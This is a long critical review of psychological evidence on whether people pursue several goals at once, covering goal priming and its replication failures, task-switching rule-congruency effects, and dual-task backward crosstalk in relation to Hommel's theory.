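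In 2001, John Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues argued that primes can activate whole goals. They found that people primed with the goal of achievement did better on intellectual tasks, persisted more when they met obstacles and were more likely to resume a task after an interruption. Persistence and resumption matter because the mere idea of achievement should fade with time, whereas a person with an unfinished goal should keep trying to reach it.

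A primed goal could also compete with the one a person has consciously adopted. In another experiment by the researchers who ran the driving study, 62 women set themselves the goal of solving as many arithmetic problems as possible. Some had studied a biography of Mother Teresa and others a biography of Margaret Thatcher. When an actor interrupted them with questions, the Mother Teresa group let the interruption last 25 seconds on average and the Thatcher group 18. As in the driving study, making a specific plan in advance removed the difference.

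In 2014, Julie Huang and Bargh built a broader theory, the selfish goal, on such findings. They proposed that goals operate independently of one another and of any central self, and that an active goal guides a person's attention, judgments and behaviour towards its own outcome, even if that outcome is bad for the person. On this view, someone's behaviour can look inconsistent because different goals guide it at different times, even though each goal guides it consistently.

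Huang and Bargh agree with Hommel that a person's aims may have unrelated sources and conflict. But in their theory whole goals compete, each with its own outcome, whereas Hommel thinks actions compete, and the criteria that favour them need not belong to any particular goal. This difference affects what a priming result could prove. If hurrying through puzzles gave the students a second goal, that would count against both the claim that only one goal is active at a time and the claim that all the demands on an action have a common source. But it would support Hommel's further claim, that goals themselves are made up of separable criteria, only if hurrying activated a criterion without a goal.

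### The elderly-walking experiments

*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) reports the best-known priming experiments. In one, people who had worked with words about rudeness interrupted the experimenter sooner and more often than people who had worked with words about politeness. In another, participants unscrambled sentences containing either neutral words or words associated with old age, such as "gullible" and "cautious". The experimenter then directed them to the lift, and an assistant with a hidden stopwatch timed their walk down the corridor.

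Penn State's *Priming effect*, a teaching page on the study, reports that participants who had read the words about old age took 8.28 seconds on average to cover the timed stretch of 9.75 metres, longer than the others. Bargh and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 participants each time. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) puts the effects at d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. An effect of 1.04 is very large for a few words in a sentence puzzle.

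Small experiments tend to exaggerate effects. With 15 people in each group, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.75. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in eight, and in each significant result the effect would appear more than twice its real size. If journals published mainly significant results, readers would see mostly large effects.

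Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. They then tested whether the experimenters' expectations mattered. According to National Geographic's *Primed by expectations*, they recruited 50 new volunteers and 10 new experimenters, and told half of the experimenters that the primed volunteers would walk more slowly and the other half the opposite. The primed volunteers walked more slowly only if their experimenter expected it.

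In the original study, the assistant who timed the participants did not know which words they had read, but the experimenter in the room did. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the priming and the experimenter's expectations both contributed to the effect. Their result shows that someone who expected the 1996 findings could have produced them without meaning to, though it doesn't prove that this happened.

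### The wider record

Goal priming has had similar problems. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) twice failed to reproduce the effect of achievement words on performance. They contrast such effects with perceptual priming, in which a person tends to see what a prime has suggested. Perceptual priming is fairly easy to explain, because related things often occur together and it makes sense to expect one after the other. It is much less obvious why words about achievement should make someone work harder. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) extends the criticism to field experiments.

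Two large meta-analyses were more favourable. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) found a small average effect, which Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) gives as d of about 0.30. Dai, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, applied several corrections for publication bias and concluded that the effect "remains robust when using the most advanced bias detection methods".

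Such corrections estimate the missing results, and they work well only if researchers' habits match the assumptions behind the corrections. If many researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, the published numbers would be misleading in ways that a correction might not fix. A replication with a plan registered in advance avoids much of this problem, because the researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data.

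Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, therefore collected only close replications, in which researchers had followed the original method as exactly as they could. They found 70, covering 49 original findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, against 3,087 in the original studies. The average effect in the original studies was d = 0.72, and in the replications it was 0.14. Whether anyone from the original team took part made a striking difference:

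| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

Mac Giolla and colleagues added the averages at a reviewer's suggestion, after registering their plan, but the count of zero successes in 52 attempts doesn't depend on them. Positive findings across the social and behavioural sciences replicate far more often, between 29% and 75% of the time, depending on how one measures success. More than a dozen projects have tested priming in several laboratories at once, and almost none succeeded.

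The replications and the meta-analyses don't cover the same range of experiments. Researchers may choose to replicate findings that are famous or that they already doubt, so the 49 findings may be less reliable than average. Mac Giolla and colleagues also left out experiments that compared the same people under different conditions, as many reaction-time experiments do. For the kind of priming they did cover, though, I expect most readers to find the replications more convincing than the meta-analyses, because correcting for bias is a poor substitute for having unbiased data.

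### What defenders of priming say

Hommel acknowledges the dispute over replication and cites both defenders and critics of the field. Molden (2014) thinks the criticism helped by making social psychologists reconsider how and when priming occurs. Some defenders suggest that the replicators lacked the original researchers' skill. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so that skill would have to be very rare.

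A better defence is that priming depends on context. Words about old age might slow people down in one culture or decade but not in another, so an exact copy of an old procedure might not activate the same ideas. This is a reasonable explanation for any single failure, and the animal experiments are an example of an effect that supposedly reverses with a small change in context. But if context made the difference, some of the 52 independent replications should have had favourable conditions, and their results should have varied widely. They varied about as much as expected from chance alone around an effect of zero.

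Defenders also argue that a failed replication refutes only one application of a theory. Someone could believe that primes influence behaviour but doubt that words about old age slow people down. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this for isolated failures, but the failures they collected come from many different applications. They conclude that advocates now have to produce successful replications by independent teams. Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming prominently in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, had already urged the original researchers to run large replications. According to Replication Index, those replications did not appear, and he later regretted relying on such small studies.

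### How much the argument can rest on priming

Hommel claims only that there is "at least some evidence" for priming of this kind. Even that may overstate the evidence from the animal names, since they belong to the type of priming with the worst record, and their effect can go in either direction. The shadowing and driving experiments are more promising because participants spent several minutes acting fast, which should have a stronger lasting effect than a few words. But one or two modest experiments in a field with this history can't support a claim about the structure of goals.

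The failures may even count against GOALIATH. If any active feature code can serve as a criterion, reading about old age should make "slow" a criterion, at least weakly, and people should then walk more slowly. Hommel can reply that words activate the code too weakly or too briefly to compete with the person's other criteria. That is plausible, but the theory doesn't specify how much activation is enough, so it would have fit the results equally well if the priming had worked. Experiments in which a tone primes the key press that previously produced it differ because people in them have learned a link between the tone and one particular movement.

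A better experiment would have to distinguish activating a criterion alone from activating a goal and from speeding people up in general. Participants could first practise two ways of sorting buttons, one quick and one neat, so that they know both. Later they would shadow a recorded speech at a fast or slow pace. The recording would set the pace, and nobody would ask them to be quick. Half of each group would then play a short game that they win by reacting quickly, and the other half would play a version in which timing doesn't matter. Finally, everyone would sort buttons by whichever method they liked.

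If rapid speech only makes people move faster, they should sort faster by either method but choose the quick one no more often than before. If it activates "fast" as a criterion, more of them should choose the quick method, and winning the game should not weaken this preference and might strengthen it, because they have just acted fast again. If rapid speech instead gives people a goal of being quick, winning should at least partly satisfy that goal and weaken the preference.

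A computer should give the instructions so that an experimenter's expectations cannot influence the participants, and a team with no stake in the outcome should preregister the analysis. The experiment would need about 234 people in each of two groups to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, and more to detect a change in that effect after the game.

The design still could not distinguish a lasting criterion from a goal of being quick that no single success could satisfy, because both would produce the same behavior. Hommel would probably see no difference between the two, since he treats long-standing needs as sources of criteria that stay active. Huang and Bargh would have to say what, apart from the preference for speed, makes the second a goal.

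## How the rules of a task not being performed still affect responses

Besides priming, Hommel cites task-switching experiments as evidence that people have several goals active at once. In these experiments, people switch between two tasks and respond faster when the task they are not doing calls for the same response. This effect is among the most reliable in task-switching research, and it involves no hidden manipulation, because the experimenter openly gives participants both tasks. It is hard to tell whether the influence comes from a second goal or only from a learned response.

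### A task-switching trial

Kiesel, Wendt and Peters (2005), in *Task switching*, had 32 students judge digits from 1 to 9, excluding 5. On each trial a square or a diamond appeared, and 200 milliseconds later a digit appeared inside it. One shape meant that students should judge whether the digit was odd or even, and the other meant that they should judge whether it was above or below five. The task varied randomly from trial to trial, and students used the same two keys for both tasks. For one student, for example, the left key might mean "odd" in one task and "below five" in the other.

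| Digit | Odd or even? | Above or below five? | Do the tasks agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | Left | Left | Yes |
| 2, 4 | Right | Left | No |
| 6, 8 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 7, 9 | Left | Right | No |

The switch cost is the loss of speed or accuracy when the task differs from the one on the previous trial. Students took an average of 776 milliseconds to respond after a switch and 694 when the task repeated, a switch cost of 82 milliseconds.

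The rule-congruency effect is that people respond faster and more accurately to digits that call for the same response in both tasks. Students took 671 milliseconds to respond to these digits and 798 to the others. They made errors on 3.7% of trials when the tasks agreed and 12.9% when they did not.

Unlike the Stroop effect, the task rule congruency effect cannot come from years of reading, because people have not learned to press the left key for odd numbers before the experiment. Meiran and Kessler point out in *The Task Rule Congruency Effect in Task Switching Reflects Activated Long-Term Memory* that the new instructions create the conflict, and that the effect nearly disappears when people perform only one of the tasks.

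### From two rules to two goals

Hommel thinks this effect obviously shows that several goals are active at once. Meiran (2005), in *Task rule-congruency and Simon-like effects in switching between spatial tasks*, concluded more narrowly that the irrelevant task set stays active. A task set is whatever links a task's stimuli to their correct responses. It determines which key to press for a 2, but it need not represent any outcome the person wants.

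Hommel's best support may come from a neurological patient whom Yehene, Meiran and Soroker described in 2005. After a few dozen trials of a switching experiment, the patient stopped switching and kept doing one task. The other task's rule still influenced the patient's responses for several hundred trials. When the experimenters then asked for only one task, the influence disappeared. Healthy people who expected a switch that never came gave similar results. The other task therefore seems to influence responses while people think they may need it, roughly as an intention on hold should.

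But a student whose only goal is to do the cued task has good reason to keep both rules available, since the next cue could indicate either task. Bugg and Braver (2016) suggest that the rule-congruency effect might reflect an optimal control system instead of a failure to ignore irrelevant rules. To find out whether a second goal is involved, we need to know what remains active.

### Is the other rule in working memory?

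The effect may occur because people hold both rules in working memory, the limited store for what they currently have in mind. If so, filling that store with something else should leave less room for the irrelevant rule and shrink the effect.

In another experiment by Kiesel and colleagues, 20 students remembered either two or five letters while they judged two digits in a row. The longer list slowed their second judgment by 31 milliseconds, but the rule-congruency effect, which averaged 41 milliseconds, did not change reliably. However, people might store letters and task rules separately, in which case remembering letters would not displace any rules.

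Kessler and Meiran (2009), in *The reaction-time task-rule congruency effect is not affected by working memory load*, used extra rules as the working memory load. Seventy-five students switched between judging the colour and the shape of a figure. A third of them did only this, while the rest also saw digits on a quarter of the trials and had to apply one additional rule or choose among three. The rule-congruency effect was 89 milliseconds with no extra tasks, 75 with one and 67 with three.

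That decline was not statistically reliable, but an experiment with groups of 25 could easily fail to detect a difference of this size. The next experiment is more convincing because the same 22 people did both versions. The effect was 55 milliseconds with one extra task and 57 with three. When Kessler and Meiran replaced the digits with figures that people judged by size, filling and line thickness, the load again did not reduce the effect.

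These results make a small, crowded store an unlikely source. They don't rule out some effect of a much heavier load, as Kessler and Meiran acknowledge. (The corresponding effect between overlapping tasks did disappear when the first task had six rules.)

### Categories in long-term memory

Meiran and Kessler proposed that the interference comes from the part of long-term memory that recent use or preparation has made easy to access. For example, when a student judges whether a 2 is odd or even, the familiar category "below five" would also become active, along with the key currently assigned to it.

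Meiran and Kessler tested this with a smiley face in one of the four cells of a square grid. Participants judged whether the face was up or down, or whether it was left or right. For a second group, they rotated the grid and the keys by 45 degrees, so that these familiar categories no longer separated the answers. This group had to judge, for example, whether the face was above or below a diagonal.

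The rule-congruency effect was 84 milliseconds in the first group and zero in the second. Both groups had similar switch costs, which suggests that both were switching tasks. Ten other people practised the rotated version for six sessions and showed an effect of 25 to 34 milliseconds from the second session onwards, presumably because the new categories had become familiar enough to interfere.

With only 12 people in each group, the estimate of zero is imprecise. The explanation also covers only speed. People made more errors at positions where the two tasks required different responses, and the size of this increase did not reliably differ between the groups. Meiran and Kessler attribute these errors to people occasionally applying the wrong rule. Even so, the difference in speed is some evidence against Hommel's inference, because if having two active tasks were enough to produce the effect,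 the second group should have shown it from the start.

### Remembering the answer to each digit

A still simpler possibility is that each digit reminds people of the key they pressed for it before. Kiesel and colleagues tested this in the experiment with the square and diamond. One task used all eight digits, but the other used only four. In the eight-digit task, students' rule-congruency effect was 179 milliseconds for digits that were also used in the other task and 75 milliseconds for digits that were not.

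More than half of the larger effect therefore depends on experience with particular digits. Part of the difference may come from students being reminded of the other task as a whole, because they were slower overall with digits they had seen in both tasks. The remaining 75 milliseconds cannot come from a remembered response to the digit. If a student had never judged whether 3 was above or below five, only the category "below five" could connect it to that key.

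*On the Role of Attention in Working Memory for Response Selection* describes the same two routes, one through categories and one directly from stimulus to response, and notes that they can operate together. Kiesel's data fit that view better than an account with either route alone.

In 2005 Darryl Schneider and Gordon Logan proposed a model in which the cue and the digit together retrieve an answer, without a change of task set. The cue for "odd or even" supports the categories "odd" and "even", while the digit 3 supports "odd" and "below five". The model multiplies the two kinds of support, so "odd" ends up with the most support.

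An example with invented numbers shows how a rule-congruency effect can arise. Suppose the cue and the digit each give 1 to the categories they support and 0.1 to the rest, and the two values for each category are multiplied. If the cue is for the odd-or-even task and the digit is 3, "odd" receives 1 × 1 = 1, "even" and "below five" each receive 0.1, and "above five" receives 0.01. The left key stands for "odd" and "below five", so it gets 1.1 of the total of 1.21, or 91%. With the digit 2, the correct key is the right one, for "even", but it gets only 1.01 of 1.21, or 83%, because "below five" now supports the wrong key. If weaker support means a slower response, people will be slower with 2 than with 3.

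Schneider and Logan's model still contains categories, but Zhou, Tian and Li (2025), in *Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control*, had some participants respond without them. The experiment used four unfamiliar symbols and two cues. One group learned that the symbols stood for digits and then judged the digits as odd or even, or as above or below five. The other group memorised the correct key for each of the eight combinations of cue and symbol, without learning what the symbols meant.

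The 41 people who memorised the combinations had no switch cost, but their rule-congruency effect in reaction times was similar to that of the 41 who knew the rules. For the memorisers, a "congruent" symbol was just one that required the same key with either cue. They did not know about the two tasks, so a second task goal cannot explain their effect. *Target-Response Associations Can Produce Response-Congruency Effects Without Task-Switching Costs* (2019) supports the same conclusion in its title.

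So people can switch between tasks without this effect appearing in their speed, as with the rotated grid, and the effect can appear when they have only one task, as with the memorised symbols. It is therefore a poor measure of how many goals a person has. These results do not show that people who know the rules ignore them. *Exploring the impact of compound retrieval strategy in the task-switching paradigm* (2025) notes that little research has examined whether such people adopt the memorising strategy on their own.

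Forrest, Monsell and McLaren compared people who had task rules with people who learned responses to particular combinations. The two groups differed substantially in how they responded to switches, rule conflicts, preparation time and new stimuli. Retrieving learned combinations can work when there are few of them, but Forrest and colleagues conclude that people naturally choose between task sets when they can see that the combinations form tasks.

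Rules can also interfere with responses before people have practised them. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* (2019) reports that instructions alone produced this interference, but reports no sign that the stimuli had become linked to the task as a whole. Participants seem to have learned which response went with which stimulus, and these pairings again amount to less than a goal.

### The episodic model

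In *An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects*, Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2020) tried to explain both switch costs and rule congruency through memory for individual events. After every trial, their computer model stores a new trace that links the stimuli present, the decision (such as "odd"), the key press and information about time. It doesn't store a summary such as "7 usually means left".

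When a new stimulus appears, it activates traces of similar events. These traces activate the decisions and responses they contain until one response reaches a threshold. The model's reaction time is the number of cycles this takes, as in HiTEC. Each retrieval weakens older traces, especially those most like the present event, so recent events have the most influence. The total amount of retrieval is also limited, so stronger support for one response leaves less for the other.

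The instructions enter the same store. Before the first trial, the model is given traces linking each cue to a task and each decision to a key, much as a participant might rehearse "odd, left" in advance. During the experiment, it retrieves these traces along with those of earlier trials, which produces rule congruency effects. If the task is now to judge whether 2 is odd or even, traces of having judged it as below five favour the left key, although the correct key is on the right.

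The model's explanation of switch costs is less obvious. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* (2026) gives the two usual explanations, which are that people need time to reconfigure the task set and that the previous task interferes with the new one. Schmidt and colleagues argue that much of the cost comes from what else repeats when the task repeats:

- In most experiments the cue can repeat only if the task does, and people process a repeated cue faster.
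- If a 7 follows a 7 and the task is the same, the correct key is also the same. If the task has changed, the trace of the last trial may favour the wrong key.
- If the left key is correct twice in a row within one task, the decision was "odd" both times. After a switch, the same key goes with a different decision, so the previous trace helps less.

Schmidt and Liefooghe (2016), in *Feature Integration and Task Switching*, separated these repetitions in people's data and found that accounting for them reduced the switch cost without eliminating it. The 2020 model reproduces the pattern of response times from that analysis, along with the benefits of repeating a cue and the different effects of repeating a response within and between tasks. Schmidt and colleagues report that several rival models miss some of these results and that their own could not fit just any pattern.

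The episodic model is attractive partly because it avoids a common gap in theories of control. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) criticizes researchers for attributing people's flexibility to functions such as "inhibition" or "updating" without explaining how these work. Hommel made a similar objection to schema models. The episodic model uses retrieval to explain much of what other theories attribute to a controller.

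Schmidt and colleagues' model still includes tasks, because its stored instructions link each cue to one. They accept that control matters in carrying out a task and that their model leaves out some important findings. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching* (2025) reports that researchers still debate what people do when they see a cue.

The traces resemble Hommel's event files but contain no action effects. The model's "goals" are instructions to make one judgment or the other, and nothing in the model represents an outcome as valuable. If such a model can produce rule congruency effects, they are better evidence for stored bindings than for goals.

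### How people keep tasks apart

Besides letting memories compete, people seem to inhibit task A when they switch from it to task B. Ulrich Mayr and Steven Keele showed this in 2000 with sequences of three tasks. People are slower to do A in the sequence A, B, A than in the sequence C, B, A, although both end with a switch from B to A. If a recently used task merely stayed active, returning to it should be easier.

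Scheil and Kleinsorge (2023), in *Inhibition during task switching is affected by the number of competing tasks*, asked whether this depends on how many tasks are possible. Thirty people judged figures by size, colour or shape. On half the trials, a signal showed in advance that one of the three tasks would not come next. Returning to a task impaired performance only when all three tasks had remained possible on all three trials of a sequence, and not in any of the other seven combinations of trials with and without the signal.

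Scheil and Kleinsorge suggest that when only two tasks are possible, evidence for one is also evidence against the other, so people have less need to inhibit the task they switched away from. With three, ruling out one still leaves two. But the result depends on one combination out of eight, and on a score combining speed and errors that the researchers adopted after seeing signs that people were trading speed against accuracy. In a further experiment, returning to a task was easier when four tasks were possible, so the need for inhibition does not simply rise with the number of tasks.

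If they are right about two tasks, people in the standard experiment with odd and even digits have little reason to suppress the other task. The experiment's rule-congruency effect may then overstate how much unfinished tasks influence people who have many things to do.

Gesine Dreisbach and colleagues have studied a different kind of protection, which they call shielding. On their account, people who have formed a task set keep out information that is irrelevant to it, but relax this protection when they switch tasks. Conflicting rules should therefore interfere more just after a switch. Kiesel's experiment found this when students judged whether digits were above or below five, with an effect of 132 milliseconds after a switch and 89 after a repetition. When students judged whether digits were odd or even, the effect was about the same after a switch (141 milliseconds) as after a repetition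 (144). The difference in the first task also has another explanation, because people have used the other rule more recently after a switch.

In a better demonstration, Dreisbach, Thomas Goschke and Hilde Haider changed the description of the task but kept the stimuli and keys the same. Participants had a switch cost if they heard the correct responses described as two tasks, but not if they learned them as a list of separate rules. Those who began with the list developed a switch cost only once the experimenters told them about the tasks. How people organise their responses must therefore affect how they perform.

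Zhou and colleagues looked for direct signs of this organisation in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When a cue appears before its stimulus, these recordings usually differ between task switches and repetitions, and researchers take the differences as signs of task control. The differences tend to disappear when cue and stimulus appear together. One explanation was that people then rely on memorised combinations instead of rules.

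In Zhou's experiments, the differences were absent in every group, including one whose members had to use the rules because their stimuli never repeated. The absence of these differences therefore can't show that people have stopped using tasks. It isn't evidence for a second active goal either, since the recordings looked alike whether or not people had two tasks to represent.

### Which claim about coherence is at stake

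Rule congruency effects refute the strictest form of the claim that one goal is active at a time, which says that nothing belonging to another task affects what a person does now. A student who presses the right key for even numbers responds more slowly to 2 if the rule in another task is to press the left key for numbers below five. This fits Hommel's idea of selection criteria fairly well, since "left" becomes active for a reason unrelated to whether 2 is even.

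A lingering response rule is not enough to show a second goal, though. The desire criterion of Heyes and Dickinson suggests a test, which none of the experiments described here ran. Experimenters could pay for correct answers in both tasks, then stop paying for one while presenting it just as often. The unpaid task's influence on responses in the other task should weaken if it came from a wish to succeed at the unpaid task, but stay much the same at first if it came from stored links between digits and keys.

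The effect has little bearing on the other three claims. Both judgments could be subgoals of following the cues, so the effect is compatible with a hierarchy. The same experimenter assigns both judgments in the same one-hour session, so they are poor examples of demands with unrelated sources. Every trial has one correct answer, so the responses don't show whether students would choose consistently between outcomes they care about.

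## How two tasks performed together influence each other

In task-switching experiments, people perform one task at a time, and the other task can affect them only through rules they used earlier or may need again. In a dual-task experiment, people perform both tasks within a second or two. While they work on the first task, they already intend to perform the second, so if the second task influences the first, this might show that two goals are active at once.

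In 1998 Hommel showed people the letter H or S in red or green. They first pressed a left or right key to indicate the colour, then said "left" or "right" (in German) to indicate the letter. For one participant, a green S might require the left key and the word "left", and a green H the left key and the word "right".

When the key matched the word they were about to say, people pressed it 75 milliseconds sooner and said the word 95 milliseconds sooner. The faster word is expected, because someone who has just pressed the left key has a head start in saying "left". The faster key press is an example of backward crosstalk, in which the second task's response affects the speed of the first task. People must have begun to work out the word before they pressed the key.

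### One response at a time

This was a problem for the leading theory of why people find it hard to do two things at once. Researchers usually study the difficulty by presenting two stimuli in quick succession and varying the interval between them. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* (Hirsch and Koch, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a tone was high or low and then whether a letter was an X or an O. They took 737 milliseconds to respond to the letter when it came 100 milliseconds after the tone, 525 when it came 400 after, and 444 when it came 800 after. The interval usually doesn't affect the first response.

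The psychologist Harold Pashler (1994) attributed the delay to a bottleneck in response selection. People can perceive one stimulus while they deal with another, but they can select only one response at a time. If the letter appears while they are still selecting a response to the tone, they can't select a response to the letter until they finish, and each millisecond earlier that the letter appears adds a millisecond to the wait. In the example, presenting the letter 300 milliseconds earlier (at 100 instead of 400) added only 212 milliseconds. This fits the theory if people had often finished selecting a response to the tone by the time they needed to select one for the later letter.

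Pashler supported the theory by making the second stimulus harder to see. This slowed people less when the tasks overlapped closely, as if they did the extra visual processing while the second task was waiting. The delay also persists after practice. Van Selst and colleagues had six people practise two tasks for 36 daily sessions. The delay fell from about 350 milliseconds to about 40, but it disappeared in only one person.

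If people can't begin to select the word until they have selected the key, the word should have no effect on the key press. Hommel's result therefore conflicts with the strict version of the bottleneck theory. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim that only one goal is active at a time, because the bottleneck lasts only a fraction of a second in each task. Someone could intend to do both tasks throughout and still select the two responses in turn.

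### Activating both responses, then selecting one

Hommel's solution was to divide response selection into two steps. First, each stimulus activates its response, which can happen for both tasks at once. Then the person settles on a response for one task at a time. When a green S appears, the colour activates "left" for the key and the letter activates "left" for the word, so the person settles on the left key sooner. With a green H, the letter activates "right", which competes with the correct key.

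The second step explains why people still respond so late in the second task. Hommel and Eglau (2002), in *Control of stimulus-response translation in dual-task performance*, reasoned that a word must be partly active within about 500 milliseconds of the letter's appearance to influence a key press at around 700 milliseconds. Yet people took another 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to say the word, so activating a response early evidently does not let people select it early.

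Another possible explanation is that people hold back the key press until they have worked out both answers. Hommel tested this with a version of the experiment in which people said "red" or "green" to indicate the letter. They pressed the key 104 milliseconds sooner when the word matched the letter's colour. When they had to wait to say the word until the letter disappeared, 1.5 seconds after it appeared, the difference shrank to 29 milliseconds. Waiting to give both answers together may therefore enlarge the effect, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

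Theorists disagree about whether the second step has to be serial. Some think people can divide a limited capacity between two selections. Others think people could select both responses at once but choose to take turns to keep the responses from interfering with each other. Hirsch and Koch describe a model of this second kind, in which a separate set of rules blocks the second task until the first has reached a certain point. Crosstalk is compatible with all these views, as long as some activation gets through before the person selects the first response.

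### The hand or the light

The second task could influence the first through its stimulus, its response, or the result the person wants to bring about. In 2000, Lien and Proctor separated the effect of the stimulus from that of the response. In their second task, one group pressed the key that an arrow pointed to, and another group pressed the opposite key. When the arrow appeared 50 milliseconds after the first stimulus, the first group responded 58 to 69 milliseconds faster in the first task if both tasks required keys on the same side. In the second group, the advantage was 45 to 54 milliseconds. The advantage depended on the side of the second key, even when the arrow pointed the other way.

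Pressing a key on the left normally has effects on the left too, such as the feel of the key under a finger. If people select movements by anticipating their effects, as ideomotor theory holds, the crosstalk might come from those effects. Janczyk, Pfister and colleagues (*Who is talking in backward crosstalk*, 2014) tested this by giving the second response an effect on the opposite side.

In the first experiment, 32 participants pressed one of two keys with the left hand to report a letter's colour, then one of two keys with the right hand to report its identity. The second keypress switched on a light on the left or right of the screen, and the instructions described switching on the light, not pressing the key, as the aim of the second task. The light was on the same side as the key for half the participants and on the opposite side for the other half. If only the hand movement mattered,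 both groups should have responded faster in the first task when the two keys they pressed were on the same side. If only the light mattered, the group with the light on the opposite side should have responded faster in the first task when the two keys were on different sides.

In the second experiment, another 32 people used their right hand to move a controller left or right so that a lever on the screen pointed at a target. The lever's tip moved in the same direction as the hand in one condition and in the opposite direction in the other. Everyone did both conditions.

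In the third experiment, with 32 more people, each key press in both tasks made a column on the screen grow, either to full height or only a little. Pressing keys on the same side in both tasks produced columns of the same height for half the participants and of different heights for the other half.

The table shows how much faster people were in the first task when both hands responded on the same side. A negative number means they were slower. The averages for the third experiment are the midpoints of the confidence intervals.

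| Effect of the second response | Hands and effects match, ms (95% confidence interval) | Hands and effects conflict, ms (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 41 (1 to 82) | −49 (−125 to 27) |
| Lever | 81 (47 to 114) | −20 (−62 to 23) |
| Column | 96 (32 to 160) | −20 (−80 to 41) |

In all three experiments, the crosstalk differed reliably between the two conditions, so the intended effects must have mattered. But none of the three reversals was significant by itself, and with the lever and the columns, the reversed crosstalk was reliably smaller than the normal crosstalk. Janczyk and colleagues concluded that intended effects contribute a good deal to crosstalk and that the movement, or how it feels, seems to contribute as well.

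We can roughly estimate how much the hand and the intended effect each contribute to the crosstalk by assuming that their contributions add. The crosstalk is then the hand's contribution plus the effect's when hands and effects match, and the hand's minus the effect's when they conflict. Half the difference between the two conditions is the effect's contribution, which is 45, 51 and 58 milliseconds in the three experiments. Half the sum is the hand's, which is −4, 31 and 38 milliseconds. The confidence intervals are wide, and the light and column experiments compared different people, so only the general pattern deserves much trust. The intended effect contributed a similar amount in each experiment, while the hand's contribution varied.

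Of the dual-task studies, the column experiment comes closest to showing two goals active at once. When a participant pressed a key to make one column grow tall, whether the next column had to be tall or short influenced them. The participant was trying to produce both heights, and the second affected an action that served only the first.

This still falls short of proof, because the participants may not have been anticipating columns. The instructions linked each colour and each letter to a high or a low column, so two rules containing the word "high" might have supported each other, much as two rules containing "left" would. Janczyk and colleagues also did not test a group that saw the columns or lights without aiming to produce them. Hommel's 1993 experiment with keys and lights suggests that the aim does matter, but its participants did only one task at a time.

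### After people stop performing the second task

Hommel and Eglau's earlier work poses a more serious difficulty. They had 80 people press a key according to a letter's colour and then say "red" or "green" according to its identity. After 100 trials, the experimenters dropped the spoken task, but the letter was still usually an H or an S for the next 100 trials.

While people performed both tasks, they pressed the key 83 to 120 milliseconds sooner, depending on the group, when the word matched the colour. After the second task ended, the advantage was still 27 to 45 milliseconds, and it lasted until the end of the session. Whether the four groups still had to pay attention to the letters or occasionally name a colour aloud made no reliable difference, and the word associated with a letter still influenced people who no longer had any reason to say it.

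The average effect did fall by more than half, from 94 milliseconds to 37. Hommel and Eglau suggest that this was because people responded faster once they had only one task, which left less time for the word to become active, though the intention people had given up could also explain the drop. In line with their suggestion, the two groups that sped up least kept about half of the effect, while the two that sped up most kept about a third, but these differences were not reliable.

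In a further experiment, 24 people performed both tasks throughout, but halfway through the experimenters reversed the rule for the second task. Someone who had said "red" for H and "green" for S now had to do the opposite. After the reversal, crosstalk fell from 85 milliseconds to 20 and was no longer reliable. If it came from the current intention, it should have followed the new rule at about full strength. Hommel and Eglau concluded that the links learned in the first half were cancelling out the new ones.

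The same could be true of the lights and columns. Participants in those experiments performed both tasks throughout, so the results can't show whether an intended effect loses its influence once people stop intending it. An experimenter could test this by telling participants halfway through the session that the lights no longer mattered and that they should respond only to the colour. If the letter still activated the side of its light, the crosstalk would reflect a learned association with an outcome rather than a present goal.

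In *Working memory involvement in dual-task performance* (2008), Ellenbogen and Meiran argued that working memory plays a larger role, because people hold the second task's rules in it while they perform the first. Hommel and Eglau had found that four rules in the first task produced about as much crosstalk as two (53 and 52 milliseconds). Ellenbogen and Meiran found the same, but with six rules the crosstalk was no longer significant. They proposed that six rules left no room in working memory for the second task's rules.

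On this account, crosstalk is a sign that people are preparing for the second task, which is at least part of having a goal on hold. But their third experiment indicated that the space is taken up by rules that link categories of stimuli to responses. As in task switching, such rules need not amount to a goal.

Giammarco, Thomson and Watter (2015), in *Dual-task backward compatibility effects are episodically mediated*, compared the two explanations by varying what people had practised. In the main part of their experiment, everyone judged a shape and then a colour, using the same two keys for both. The analysis covered 96 people in four groups, who had first practised different tasks one at a time:

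- People who had practised both the shape and the colour task showed crosstalk from the start.
- People who had practised only the shape task, or neither task, showed none in the first half and some in the second.
- People who had practised the colour task alongside an unrelated task, judging whether letters were upper or lower case, showed none in either half.

The last result is hard to explain if crosstalk depends on keeping the colour rules in mind or on a simple link between colours and keys, because practice should have made the rules easier to keep in mind and the link stronger. Practice did make this group faster at the colour task. Giammarco and colleagues think that people store each response with its context, and that memories of judging colours in a different context interfered with forming new ones.

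The prediction that the wrong practice would be worse than none came from Hommel's earlier work on event files. The evidence is modest, since each group had about 25 people and the crosstalk result came from the third of trials in which both stimuli appeared together. In a second experiment, what people had learned about the second task interfered with crosstalk under a new, conflicting rule, much as Hommel and Eglau had found.

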